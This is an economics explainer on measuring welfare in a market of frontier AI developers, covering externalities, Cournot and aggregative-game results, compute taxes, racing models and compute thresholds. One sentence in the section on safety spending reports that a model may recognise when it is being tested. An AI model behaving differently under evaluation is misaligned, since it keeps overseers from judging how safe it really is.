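# Industry-wide measures for judging welfare in a market of AI developers

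## What a regulator of AI developers wants to know and what it can see

Governments often judge an industry by a few industry-wide measures, which are numbers computed over all the firms in it, such as total output, tonnes of a pollutant, or an index of how concentrated sales are. Collecting these numbers usually costs far less than inspecting every firm. This method is hard to apply to the market for advanced AI models, where a small group of companies (developers) compete to build the most capable models, and some of the danger from that work falls on people who never bought anything from them.

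Suppose a regulator learns that AI developers' total compute and reported safety spending have both doubled since last year. Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train, study and run AI models. The regulator wants to know whether society is better off and whether a tax on compute would help. It must first decide whose gains and losses count, then find out how much the answers depend on differences between developers that the totals don't show.

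### Whose gains count

Social welfare is consumers' gains plus developers' profits minus expected harm to everyone else. Market surplus leaves out the harm. The developers' joint payoff is narrower still, counting only the sum of what they expect to earn, allowing for the chance that a catastrophe wipes them out.

An invented example, in billions of dollars a year, shows how the three scores can differ. Developers move slowly and charge high prices in outcome A, while in outcome B they move fast and charge low prices.

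| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers' gains | 40 | 80 |
| Developers' profits (joint payoff) | 60 | 40 |
| Market surplus | 100 | 120 |
| Expected harm to everyone else | 10 | 50 |
| Social welfare | 90 | 70 |

Developers acting together would pick A, and an official who looked only at market surplus would pick B. Social welfare is also higher in A, but the developers' choice matches the public interest only by coincidence. If the harm in B were 20 instead of 50, welfare in B would be 100, and only the developers would still prefer A.

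This distinction matters because economists often measure competition between developers against the developers' joint payoff. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares racing developers with a common rule that maximises their total payoff. Gan warns that this rule is not a social optimum, because it leaves out consumers' gains and outside losses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares what firms invest in safety with what would be best for their industry, and finds a collective-action problem. But in that model, a legal minimum for safety investment has an ambiguous effect on industry profit and market welfare. A low minimum changes nothing, and a very strict one may drive the AI provider out of the market.

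### Why developers take too much risk

An externality is a harm or benefit that someone causes to other people without paying or being paid for it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives an example. Utilities build capacity for the demand they expect from data centers. If the data centers then use less than that, utilities may, with regulators' approval, spread the cost over other customers, so a household's bill can rise even though its own use has not.

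Catastrophes work the same way on a larger scale. Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by releasing a model early, but doing so would add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that would cost the developer its entire value of $500 billion and everyone else $10 trillion. Even if the developer fully counts its own ruin, its expected loss is only $0.5 billion, so it goes ahead if it ignores losses to others. Everyone else's expected loss is $10 billion, so society loses unless customers gain at least $8.5 billion from the early release.

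Rivalry makes this worse, even if only the developers' own losses count. In a model with three developers, Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the hazard, meaning the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet, before a developer will accept the delay. Under a common rule, the required reduction is 0.25 percent, which is just the cost of waiting a month for profits. A developer deciding alone requires 0.75 percent, because its speed endangers three companies' stakes and it counts only its own. If a commercial prize also tends to go to whoever arrives early, the figure rises to 8.3 percent. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and Gan does not offer them as estimates. Counting outside losses would lower the reduction that society requires below 0.25 percent, while counting what customers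 lose by waiting would raise it again.

Self-interest provides some restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care about a disaster only because it would end their own future profits. The firms race when the risk is low, but hold back when it is high enough that racing is no longer an equilibrium. The paper notes that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted any of society's losses.

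Externalities can also be benefits, which makes it harder to judge welfare by counting bad behaviour. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), an investor in one sector's AI ignores the useful work that expanding that AI brings about in another sector. A small expansion raised human welfare in 25 of 27 parameter settings, but it reduced total "AI diversion" (roughly, AI effort that goes to something other than what people want from it) in only 14. So in at least 11 settings, welfare rose while total diversion did not fall.

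### When a measure is enough

Some notation helps from here on. Number the developers from 1 to N. Developer i has output and compute q_i, one symbol for both, on the simplifying assumption that sales grow with the capacity a developer runs. Its safety spending, s_i, is the money or compute it reports as devoted to reducing harm from its models. Safety quality, a_i, is how much risk a unit of that spending removes. Harm intensity, e_i, is the expected outside harm per unit of q_i that remains after the safety work, so e_i falls as a_i or s_i rises. If harms simply add up, then

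W = C + P − (e_1 q_1 + e_2 q_2 + … + e_N q_N),

where W is social welfare, C consumers' gains and P developers' profits.

A measure, or a small set of measures, is sufficient if firm-level detail would not change the verdict on welfare of a regulator who already knows it. No one appears to have proved or tested sufficiency for AI developers specifically. The theory does contain similar summary numbers for other questions. Fudenberg and Koh reduce a curve of disaster risk to one "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual curve. Given the speed of safety progress and the profit parameters, that number determines whether racing, restraint or both are equilibria in their model. It helps predict what two firms do, but it does not rank the results for society.

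One kind of verdict a regulator may want is a ranking of whole market states, such as this year against last year, or a market of three developers against one of six. A measure can provide this only if any two markets with the same value of the measure have the same welfare, so a single counterexample rules it out. Suppose two developers cause outside harm of e_1 = 1 and e_2 = 3 per unit of compute, and their total compute is 100. Outside harm is 200 if they split the compute equally, but 140 if the less harmful developer has 80. If consumers' gains and profits are equal in both cases, total compute cannot rank the two.

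The other task is to determine whether a small policy change raises or lowers welfare. Suppose a policy cuts every developer's compute by 1 percent, at a total cost of 0.8 to consumers and developers. The harm avoided is 2.0 under the equal split and 1.4 under the unequal one. It is at least 1.0 under any split, because no developer has a harm intensity e_i below 1. The cut therefore raises welfare however the compute is divided, and the regulator needs to know only the total compute, the cost and a lower bound on e_i. If the cost were 1.7, the regulator would also need to know about the split, because the cut would raise welfare under the equal split and lower it under the unequal one.

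### Small changes and large ones

Economists have a well-developed method for the second task. *Sufficient Statistics for Welfare Analysis* (Chetty 2009) reviews work in public economics that expresses the welfare effect of a policy as a formula in a few measurable responses, instead of in the preferences and costs of everyone concerned. According to *Sufficient Statistics Revisited* (Kleven 2020), the method is attractive because economists can use it to evaluate a policy without estimating a fully specified model.

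A tax on compute shows how this works. Let t be the tax per unit, m the developers' markup over their costs, e a harm intensity common to all developers, and Q total compute. Raise t slightly. On the units that people go on buying, whatever buyers and developers lose the treasury gains, and this nets out. The units that disappear are ones whose buyers valued them at barely more than the price, so those buyers lose almost nothing. What society gives up on each is the gap between price and cost, which is t + m. What it avoids is e. Hence

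change in W = (t + m − e) × change in Q.

Since the tax lowers Q, welfare rises whenever e exceeds t + m. The regulator needs the tax, the markup, the harm per unit and the response of one total, and no customer's demand curve or developer's cost curve. (If e_i differs between developers, the response of the total is in general no longer enough.)

All of this holds only near the point where the regulator measured the response. Suppose developers produce at a cost of 4 a unit and add no markup, buyers take 10 units at that price and one unit fewer for each increase of 1, and every unit does outside harm of 3. Starting from no tax, the formula gives a welfare gain of 3 for each unit of tax, so it predicts a gain of 24 from a tax of 8. But welfare actually falls by 8. Output drops from 10 to 2, which avoids harm worth 24, but the lost units were worth 32 more to their buyers than they cost to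 make. As the tax rises, the units lost are worth more to their buyers, from barely over 4 for the first to nearly 12 for the last.

The error can be much bigger for catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, a month of delay at racing speed reduces cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points, and the common rule would add 51 months. A regulator that extrapolated from today's reading would multiply the two and predict a reduction of about 4.2, three times the entire cumulative hazard of 1.39 at full speed. The prediction is too high because each month of delay removes less hazard than the one before.

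A regulator that sees a market only before and after a large change may still be unable to tell whether welfare rose or fell. In *Robust Welfare under Imperfect Competition*, von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2026) derive the range of welfare changes consistent with two snapshots of price, quantity and tax. In the example above, a regulator that saw only 10 units at a price of 4 and 2 units at a price of 12 would know that consumers lost between 16 and 80. After adding 16 of tax revenue and 24 of avoided harm, the change in welfare could be anything from a gain of 24 to a loss of 40. von Beringe and Whitmeyer narrow such ranges with limits on the shape of demand, on how much of a tax reaches the price, and on market power. Their total surplus covers consumers, producers and the treasury, so a regulator would still need an estimate of outside harm from another source.

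### What is visible

| Quantity | What a regulator can learn |
|---|---|
| q_i as compute | Can observe or estimate; the split between uses is only partly visible |
| q_i as output | Can observe where a developer publishes accounts |
| s_i, safety spending | Sees what the developer reports, under the developer's own definition |
| a_i, safety quality | Cannot see directly |
| e_i, harm intensity | Can estimate for some local harms; cannot see for catastrophes |

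Compute is the easiest of these to observe because it takes the form of chips, buildings and electricity. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports, based on earlier work, that outsiders can detect and count compute, and that cloud providers can see whether a job trains a model or runs one for users. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, and even genuine safety research can make models more capable. Similarly, utilities meter electricity exactly, but Faivre and Cen point out that separating AI-related use from the rest is much harder.

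A regulator can also learn from company accounts, though few developers publish them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made its prospectus public in October 2026 and would be the first standalone frontier developer to list its shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). OpenAI has put off its listing to next year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, of which at most 27 percent went to serving customers. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers.

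Safety spending is harder to see. An earlier draft of the prospectus, which Reuters reviewed, gave no figure for spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). Elsewhere, Anthropic reported that 6 percent of the compute for its AI research and development went to safety in one sample week in July. That share is a rough measure of s_i, but it gives no information about a_i. According to the draft, a model may know when it is being tested, which makes a_i hard to judge even from inside the company. Outside auditors may help, though the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, does not require the results to be published.

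Harm intensity is even harder to estimate for catastrophes, where it matters most. The catastrophe forecasts that Gan collects include 75 percent, 25 percent, and survey medians of 5 to 10 percent among AI researchers, and they do not all concern the same event. Developers' internal models can also be ahead of the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer lag between the two makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A regulator that watches only released models has the same outdated information as the rival.

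Given what it can see, the regulator has five options. Total compute is the most physical measure, and an industry running more of it can both produce more and do more damage. Total safety spending might show whether protection is keeping up with capability, if a unit of spending buys about the same protection everywhere. The number and relative size of developers could serve as a proxy for how hard they race one another. Observed harm across the industry would let the regulator respond to damage without examining its causes. Finally, the regulator could collect firm-level data instead of relying on totals, but this costs more and still leaves a_i and much of e_i to guesswork.

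## The case that industry totals can be enough

Industry totals cost the least to collect of these options, and economists have proved that they are enough to judge welfare in some markets. The proofs come from the general theory of oligopoly (markets with a few large sellers), and they show what would have to be true of AI developers for a regulator to manage without firm-level data.

### Aggregative games

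In an aggregative game, unlike in most markets, a firm doesn't have to think about each rival separately, because each player's payoff depends only on its own action and on the aggregate, a single number that sums up everybody's actions. *Aggregative Games and Oligopoly Theory* (Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin, 2019) includes R&D races, the overuse of common resources and many models of oligopoly among its examples.

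The simplest oligopoly of this kind is the Cournot model, in which firms sell an identical product, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. If a developer's rivals sell 4 units in total, it doesn't matter to the developer whether one rival sells all 4 or two sell 2 each, because the price is the same.

The aggregate does not necessarily also determine consumer welfare, let alone everyone else's. Whether it does has to be worked out for each model, and Cournot is the easiest one to start with.

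### Three developers

Suppose that buyers will pay a price P = a − bQ for each unit when total output is Q. (Here a, without a subscript, is the price at which nobody buys, and has nothing to do with safety quality a_i.) Developer i has a constant unit cost c_i, and each unit of output takes one unit of compute. Its profit is

(a − bQ − c_i) × q_i.

If the developer sells slightly more, it earns the margin P − c_i on the extra output, but it also pushes down the price of everything it already sells, which costs it b q_i per extra unit. It stops expanding when the two are equal:

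P − c_i = b q_i.

A developer's profit is its margin times its output, so it equals b q_i². The industry's profit is b times the sum of the squared outputs. This is where the concentration index comes in. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of squared market shares, and runs from near 0 for many small firms to 1 for a single firm. The sum of squared outputs is Q² × HHI, so industry profit is bQ² × HHI. Consumers' gains are the triangle between the demand line and the price, which has width Q and height bQ, so they come to bQ²/2. Adding the two gives

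market surplus = bQ² × (1/2 + HHI).

So a regulator that knows b can calculate consumers' gains from total output alone, and the whole market surplus from total output and HHI, without knowing any developer's costs.

The costs do affect what Q turns out to be, but only through their sum. Adding up the condition P − c_i = b q_i over all N developers and solving for Q gives

Q = (Na − (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N)) / (b(N + 1)).

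With a = 10 and b = 1, we can compare a market where three developers have unit costs of 1, 2 and 3 with one where all three have a unit cost of 2.

| | Unit costs 1, 2, 3 | Unit costs 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Total output | 6 | 6 |
| Price | 4 | 4 |
| HHI | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Consumers' gains | 18 | 18 |
| Developers' profits | 14 | 12 |
| Market surplus | 32 | 30 |

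The extra 2 of surplus in the unequal market comes entirely from lower production costs. The lowest-cost developer makes half the output there, so 6 units cost 10 to produce instead of 12.

We can also find the equilibrium by guessing the total supply, working out how much each developer would supply given that total, and checking whether those amounts add up to the guess. If the total were 5, the price would be 5, and developers with costs of 1, 2 and 3 would want to supply 4, 3 and 2, which adds up to 9. If the total were 6, the price would be 4, and they would want to supply 3, 2 and 1, which adds up to 6, so 6 is the equilibrium. Economists like aggregative games because this method only has to find one number, however many developers there are.

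The equal totals in the table illustrate a more general result. Bergstrom and Varian (1985), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Independent of the Distribution of Agents' Characteristics?*, give examples of equilibria that don't depend on how a characteristic varies across agents, and a theorem that characterises when this happens. The Cournot result doesn't require a straight demand line. For any demand curve P(Q) with slope P′(Q), adding up the developers' conditions gives N × P(Q) + Q × P′(Q) = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N, where the costs again appear only as a sum.

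The prediction of total output holds only if every developer stays in the market. Unit costs of 0, 1 and 5 also add up to 6, but the third developer can't cover its costs at a price of 4, so it leaves. The other two then produce about 6.3 between them, rather than the predicted 6. The surplus formula still works for the two that remain.

The difference between 32 and 30 also generalises. *Unequal Treatment of Identical Agents in Cournot Equilibrium* (Shaffer and Salant, 1999) shows that making firms' unit costs more unequal without changing their sum lowers total production costs, while revenue and consumers' gains stay the same. A government that treats identical firms identically may therefore be giving up some surplus. *Unequal Treatment of Identical Polluters in Cournot Equilibrium* (Jensen and Andersen) applies the idea to emission quotas and finds that an unequal split is best only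 in some cases.

### Adding outside harm

If every unit of compute does the same outside harm e, total harm is eQ, and

W = bQ² × (1/2 + HHI) − eQ.

Total compute and HHI are still enough to judge welfare. With e = 2, harm is 12 in both of the markets above, and social welfare is 20 in the first and 18 in the second. The regulator can rank these two markets without knowing e, because total compute is the same in both.

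When total compute changes, a regulator has to know something about e, the harm done by each unit of compute, though perhaps not much. Suppose that unit costs were 3, 3 and 4 last year and are 1, 2 and 3 this year. Total compute has risen from 5 to 6, and market surplus has risen by 10.5, from 21.5 to 32. Society is better off unless e is more than 10.5, so the regulator only needs to be confident about whether e is above or below that figure.

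The harm doesn't have to be proportional to compute either. If it is a known function of Q, perhaps one that rises slowly at first and then steeply, the regulator can subtract that function instead of eQ. But harm must depend on total compute and not on whose compute it is. This condition would fail if, for instance, the least careful developer alone determined the risk of catastrophe.

Judging a policy can take even less information than ranking two markets. If both markets in the table face a tax of 1 on each unit of compute, every developer cuts its output by 0.25, whatever its costs, so the total falls to 5.25. Market surplus, including the tax revenue, falls from 32 to 30.22 in the unequal market and from 30 to 28.22 in the equal one, a loss of 1.78 in both. A regulator that knew only total compute, the demand line and the number of developers could calculate this loss, even though it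 couldn't tell whether market surplus was 32 or 30. The tax avoids harm of 0.75e, so it raises welfare in both markets if e is above about 2.4.

This doesn't depend on Cournot competition being the right model, at least for small taxes and similar firms. Adachi and Fabinger (2018), in *Multi-Dimensional Pass-Through and Welfare Measures under Imperfect Competition*, summarise how firms compete in a "conduct index", which is lower when competition is fiercer. They report that when demand is linear, unit costs are constant and there is no tax yet, the market surplus lost per dollar of revenue from a small tax equals the conduct index times the rise in price per dollar of tax. In the equal-cost market, the index is 1/3 and the price rises by 75 cents per dollar of tax, so the first dollar of revenue costs 25 cents of surplus. The loss per dollar is higher for larger taxes, so the tax of 1 loses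 1.78, which is more than a quarter of the 5.25 it raises. The conduct index and the price rise both describe the industry rather than any one developer. Adachi and Fabinger extend their framework to firms that differ, but the simplest set of sufficient statistics is for firms that are alike.

An even stronger result holds if new firms can enter freely. In the long-run model of Anderson and colleagues, small firms enter until the last one just breaks even. Profits fall as the aggregate rises, so this happens at only one value of the aggregate. If two large firms merge and cut back, new firms enter until the aggregate returns to that value. When consumer welfare depends only on the aggregate, the merger leaves consumers no better or worse off, and its welfare effect is the change in the merging firms' profits. Anderson and colleagues conclude that this calls for laissez-faire. If the aggregate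 is total compute and every unit does the same harm, outside harm won't change either.

This argument relies on free entry, which is hard to see in frontier AI given how much Anthropic spends on compute. Even with free entry, it would only support leaving mergers and similar changes alone. Total compute could still be far too high, since neither the entrants nor the large developers pay for the harm it causes.

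### When the products differ

AI models aren't identical, and their developers usually set prices rather than quantities. Nocke and Schutz (2018), in *Multiproduct-Firm Oligopoly*, show that a single aggregate can work here too. In their model, each firm sells several products and competes on price, and firms and products can differ in any way in cost and appeal. Each product contributes a term that shrinks as its price rises, and the aggregate H is the sum of these terms. In their 2016 working paper, they show that consumers' gains equal the logarithm of H, up to a constant, so which firm supplies which part of H makes no difference to consumers as a group.

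H depends on the price and appeal of every product, so a regulator can't measure it directly. But under logit demand, a standard model in which customers' tastes vary randomly and each picks the option they like best, a regulator can infer H from the share of potential customers who buy nothing. The chance that a customer picks an option is that option's term divided by H, and buying nothing has a term of 1, so this share is 1/H. If it falls from 50 to 25 percent, H has doubled from 2 to 4. Under logit demand, consumers' gains are μ ln H per potential customer, where μ measures in dollars how much tastes vary. The doubling therefore raises gains by 0.69μ each, or about $7 a month if μ is $10 a month. In principle, a regulator that knew μ could track consumers' gains by surveying how many people pay for AI at all, without asking whose model they use.

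All this rests on a strong assumption about how customers switch between products. Anderson and colleagues prove that, when firms compete on price and income doesn't affect demand for the product, consumer welfare depends only on the aggregate if and only if demand satisfies the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", meaning that the ratio of demand for any two products depends only on the prices of those two. A developer that cut the price of a coding model would then have to take the same proportion of customers from rival coding models as from companion chatbots. It seems much more likely to take them mostly from rival coding models.

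The condition fails, for example, when demand for imperfect substitutes is linear. Suppose two developers' prices start at 10, and each unit sold lowers the seller's own price by 1 and the other's by 0.5. This game is aggregative, but the total isn't enough to judge consumers' welfare.

| | Each sells 3 | One sells 5, the other 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 6 | 6 |
| Value to buyers | 46.5 | 44.5 |
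| Payments | 33 | 29 |
| Consumers' gains | 13.5 | 15.5 |

Buyers value the uneven bundle less because each additional unit of the same product is worth less to them. *Cost Variations in a Differentiated Good Oligopoly* makes the general point that an even split of a fixed total maximises households' utility. In this example, however, consumers' gains are 2 higher under the uneven split, because the developer that sells 5 units has to charge so little. If production costs are the same in both cases, market surplus is 2 lower under the uneven split. A regulator that knew only total output would miss both changes.

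### HHI as a measure of surplus

Even when H is enough to measure consumers' gains, it doesn't measure how efficiently firms provide them. Nocke and Schutz find that firms generally set different markups, which leaves some firms too large and others too small. In the Cournot example, the developers with unit costs of 1 and 3 both charge 4, so their markups are 3 and 1. Buyers have no reason to prefer the lower-cost developer, although society would save by moving output to it. HHI captured this inefficiency in the formula for market surplus.

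HHI may also be useful when products differ. Nocke and Schutz, in *An Aggregative Games Approach to Merger Analysis in Multiproduct Firm Oligopoly*, find that HHI is an adequate measure of how much oligopoly distorts both consumers' gains and total surplus. Their result covers "nested" demand models, which put similar products into groups and let customers switch more readily within a group than between groups. That would partly fix the problem in the coding model example.

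But a regulator has to know why HHI has changed. In the three-developer example, surplus rose with HHI because total output stayed the same and more of it came from the cheapest developer. A merger also raises HHI, but if it brings no savings, it raises prices too. *Concentration-Based Inference for Evaluating Horizontal Mergers* (Paul Koh, 2025) finds that the resulting loss to consumers is roughly proportional to the rise in HHI and doesn't depend on how high HHI was before.

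But the proportion varies from merger to merger. The simplest version of Koh's logit formula, in which each firm sells one product, calculates consumers' loss by multiplying the rise in HHI by the size of the market, then dividing by buyers' price sensitivity and by (1 − s_A)(1 − s_B), where s_A and s_B are the merging firms' shares of all potential customers. A merger between two developers with 10 percent each would raise HHI by 0.02, as would a merger between developers with 50 and 2 percent, but by this formula the second would cost consumers about 65 percent more.

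### How well AI developers fit the conditions

The Cournot formula assumes constant unit costs, which is at best partly true for AI developers. Serving one more customer may well cost about the same as serving the last, but most of Anthropic's computing costs are for research and training, which don't rise with each sale. The regulator could account for this by collecting one more total, the industry's fixed costs, and subtracting it from the surplus. A bigger problem is that compute no longer moves one for one with output, so the regulator would need total output to calculate the surplus and total compute to calculate the harm. Unit costs may also rise as developers expand if chips are scarce.

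The link between HHI and profits also requires developers to maximise their current profits. A developer that sells below cost to win users earns less than b q_i², so the formula would overstate the industry's profits. A regulator could check this assumption with a few companies' accounts, because under Cournot competition a developer with three times the sales of another should have three times the margin per unit. Price competition isn't obviously a better description. Adachi and Fabinger point out that it ignores friction in scaling up production, while quantity competition assumes that a firm can't produce more when a rival suddenly raises its price. Developers with limited computing capacity are probably somewhere in between.

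Demand is harder to estimate because the market is changing so fast. The surplus formula needs no adjustment if the only change is that existing buyers become willing to pay more for every unit, since a doesn't appear in it. But if b changes, the formula needs the new value. For example, if the number of buyers doubles and each has the same demand as before, b falls by half. In the three-developer example, output then doubles to 12 and consumers' gains double to 36. A regulator still using the old b would calculate those gains as 72.

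The most doubtful condition is that harm intensity, e_i, is the same for every developer, which made harm easy to include in the formula. This may be reasonable for some local harms, since a megawatt of demand strains a crowded grid about equally whichever developer draws the power. It's much less plausible for catastrophes, because a developer that does effective safety work lowers its own e_i. If e_i were the same for all developers, either no developer's safety work would be effective or everyone's would be equally effective.

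## Total compute as the measure

If harm intensity, e, is the same for every developer, total compute tracks outside harm. Advocates of regulating AI by compute usually make a weaker claim. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the best available way to identify models that deserve a regulator's attention. They don't propose adding it up across the industry, but several of their reasons also apply to a total.

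Compute is easy to count. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so a training run of 10^26 operations would keep 10,000 of these chips busy for a year. Developers plan such expensive runs carefully, so a regulator can ask for the figure before training begins, but it can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Cloud companies can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Developers also have a reason not to game the measure, because using less compute with the same methods produces a less capable model.

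The most disputed part of the case is that compute tracks risk. Researchers have found in past training runs that a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as training compute grows, a pattern described by "scaling laws". Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue goals nobody intended. Heim and Koessler accept that all of these links are loose and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". The looseness adds up quickly. If the links from compute to smaller errors, from smaller errors to capability, and from capability to risk each had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

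So they want to use compute as a first filter, and tests of the model itself to determine what precautions its developer must take. The European Union's AI Act works roughly like this. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, though it can try to rebut the presumption. A 2023 American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure in SB 53, a law that took effect in 2026.

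A compute threshold for single models doesn't justify using the industry's total compute as a measure, though. Ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 operations each add up to the same total as one model trained with 9 × 10^25. The EU's presumption covers only the single large model, and scaling laws support this distinction, since they relate a model's capability to its own training run. A regulator that relies on the total has to assume either that the relative sizes of training runs stay the same or that the harm comes from something that adds up across models, such as electricity use.

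### How much compute there is

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates this estimate to January and adds that the chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so all these chips running at full speed could perform 10^26 operations in about two hours.

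Growth is harder to estimate precisely. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's work, gives a 90 percent interval of six to eight months for the doubling time, or growth of 2.7 to 4.1 times a year. Over two years, that range compounds to growth of about 7 to 17 times. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. Both estimates can be right, because the newer one measures sales instead of the accumulated stock and starts after a surge in 2023.

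A regulator would also have to know which chips it was counting. The manufacturer Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But these companies rent out many of their chips, and much of the world's AI compute isn't used by the leading AI developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A world total therefore covers far more than the industry that a regulator wants to judge.

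Working out who uses the chips from who owns them takes guesswork. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that its estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's yearly power figures and assumes that the chips OpenAI adds each year match the mix that Nvidia sold. If OpenAI got newer chips than the average customer, the estimate would be too low.

### The same compute, used differently

How developers use compute can matter more than how much they have. In Gan's model of racing developers, compute grows along the same path however they behave, so differences in risk come entirely from how they use it.

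Installed compute K doubles every six months. Each developer divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. In the racing scenario, customers get 45 percent, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent. Capability F starts at 0, when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research, and ends at 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In between, it advances at

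pace = φ(F) × √(xK),

where x is the research share, the fraction of compute that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive that research is with a model of capability F. Better models speed up research, so φ(F) is ten times as high at the end as at the start. The square root means that a developer must quadruple its research compute to double its pace.

The danger at any moment is

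hazard = (h(F) + k(F) × pace) × e^(−S).

The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use. The term k(F) × pace is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. S is safety knowledge, which builds up month by month and reduces both dangers. At a safety share of 5 percent, a year of safety work cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

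A developer that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger at that level. It loses less time than one might expect, because compute keeps growing while it waits. The number of months T that the whole period takes follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x).

This gives 18 months at a research share of 50 percent and 22 months at 25 percent. A developer would take 69 months only if it cut its research share to 0.06 percent. The last column below is calculated from the model's rate of compute growth.

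| | Research share | Months to the end | Chance of catastrophe | Total compute at the end (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% | 8 |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% | 32 |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% | about 2,900 |

A regulator that compared these outcomes on the same date would find the same total compute in each. If it compared them at the moment when AI surpasses human scientists, the safest would have about 360 times as much compute as the most dangerous, so using compute as a measure of harm would rank the outcomes in reverse order of danger.

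Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both are scenario inputs, not estimates. Gan also tunes the model so that racing developers choose a research share of 50 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent.

The direction of the result also depends on safety knowledge building up over time. Without that, slower research would only mean longer exposure, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The comparison also doesn't show whether social welfare is higher under the common rule. Customers' share of compute rises from 45 to about 95 percent, but they wait much longer for better AI models, and the model has no prices for weighing one against the other.

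### Making compute more expensive

Since compute grows by assumption in Gan's model, it can't tell a regulator what a tax on compute would do. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers decide how much compute to buy at a given price and how to divide it between performance and safety. Performance determines who wins the race:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β.

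A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. Its safety work determines the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster:

safety odds = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ.

A and B are constants, while α and β describe how quickly safety and performance respond to compute. The important parameter, θ, describes how much harder it gets to make a model safe as its performance improves. In the basic version, if any developer causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss. Each developer chooses how much compute to use on safety and on performance to maximise its expected winnings minus its expected loss from disaster and the cost of its compute.

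With identical developers, a higher price of compute makes disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is θ = 1, and that cheaper compute leads every developer to double the compute it uses for performance and for safety. Performance rises by 41 percent. The extra safety compute alone would improve the safety odds by 41 percent, but the higher performance worsens them. Overall, the odds improve by 19 percent if θ is 0.5 and fall by 29 percent if θ is 2. For two developers that each start with odds of 4 to 1 against causing a disaster, the chance that neither causes one rises from 64 percent to 68 percent in the first case and falls to 55 percent in the second.

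This example holds the split between safety and performance fixed, but developers in the model can change it. Jensen and colleagues therefore computed the equilibria for many combinations of parameters and checked that the rule held in each. They say this isn't a proof. The rule also covers only price changes that apply to every developer; cheaper compute for one developer can raise or lower safety.

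A rise in total compute could therefore be good or bad for safety, even in an industry of identical developers. Heim and Koessler report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.1 years for the chips used in machine learning. Whether cheaper compute makes disaster more likely in this model depends on θ, which nobody has measured for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 study of language models, which found that helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly with model size, but this is weak evidence about preventing disasters with much stronger models.

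Jensen doesn't think that changing the price of compute is an especially promising way to improve safety. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, his summary of the paper, posted under the name quevivasbien, he prefers subsidies with conditions attached, such as a discount for developers that pass a safety audit. Such subsidies would require a regulator to look at individual developers.

### Getting more out of the same compute

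Even if developers never changed how they divided their compute, a unit of it would soon produce more capability, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If this efficiency tripled each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train last year would take 3.3 × 10^25 this year. After about two years and one month, it would take only 10^25, so a model that California's threshold once covered would fall below the EU's as well.

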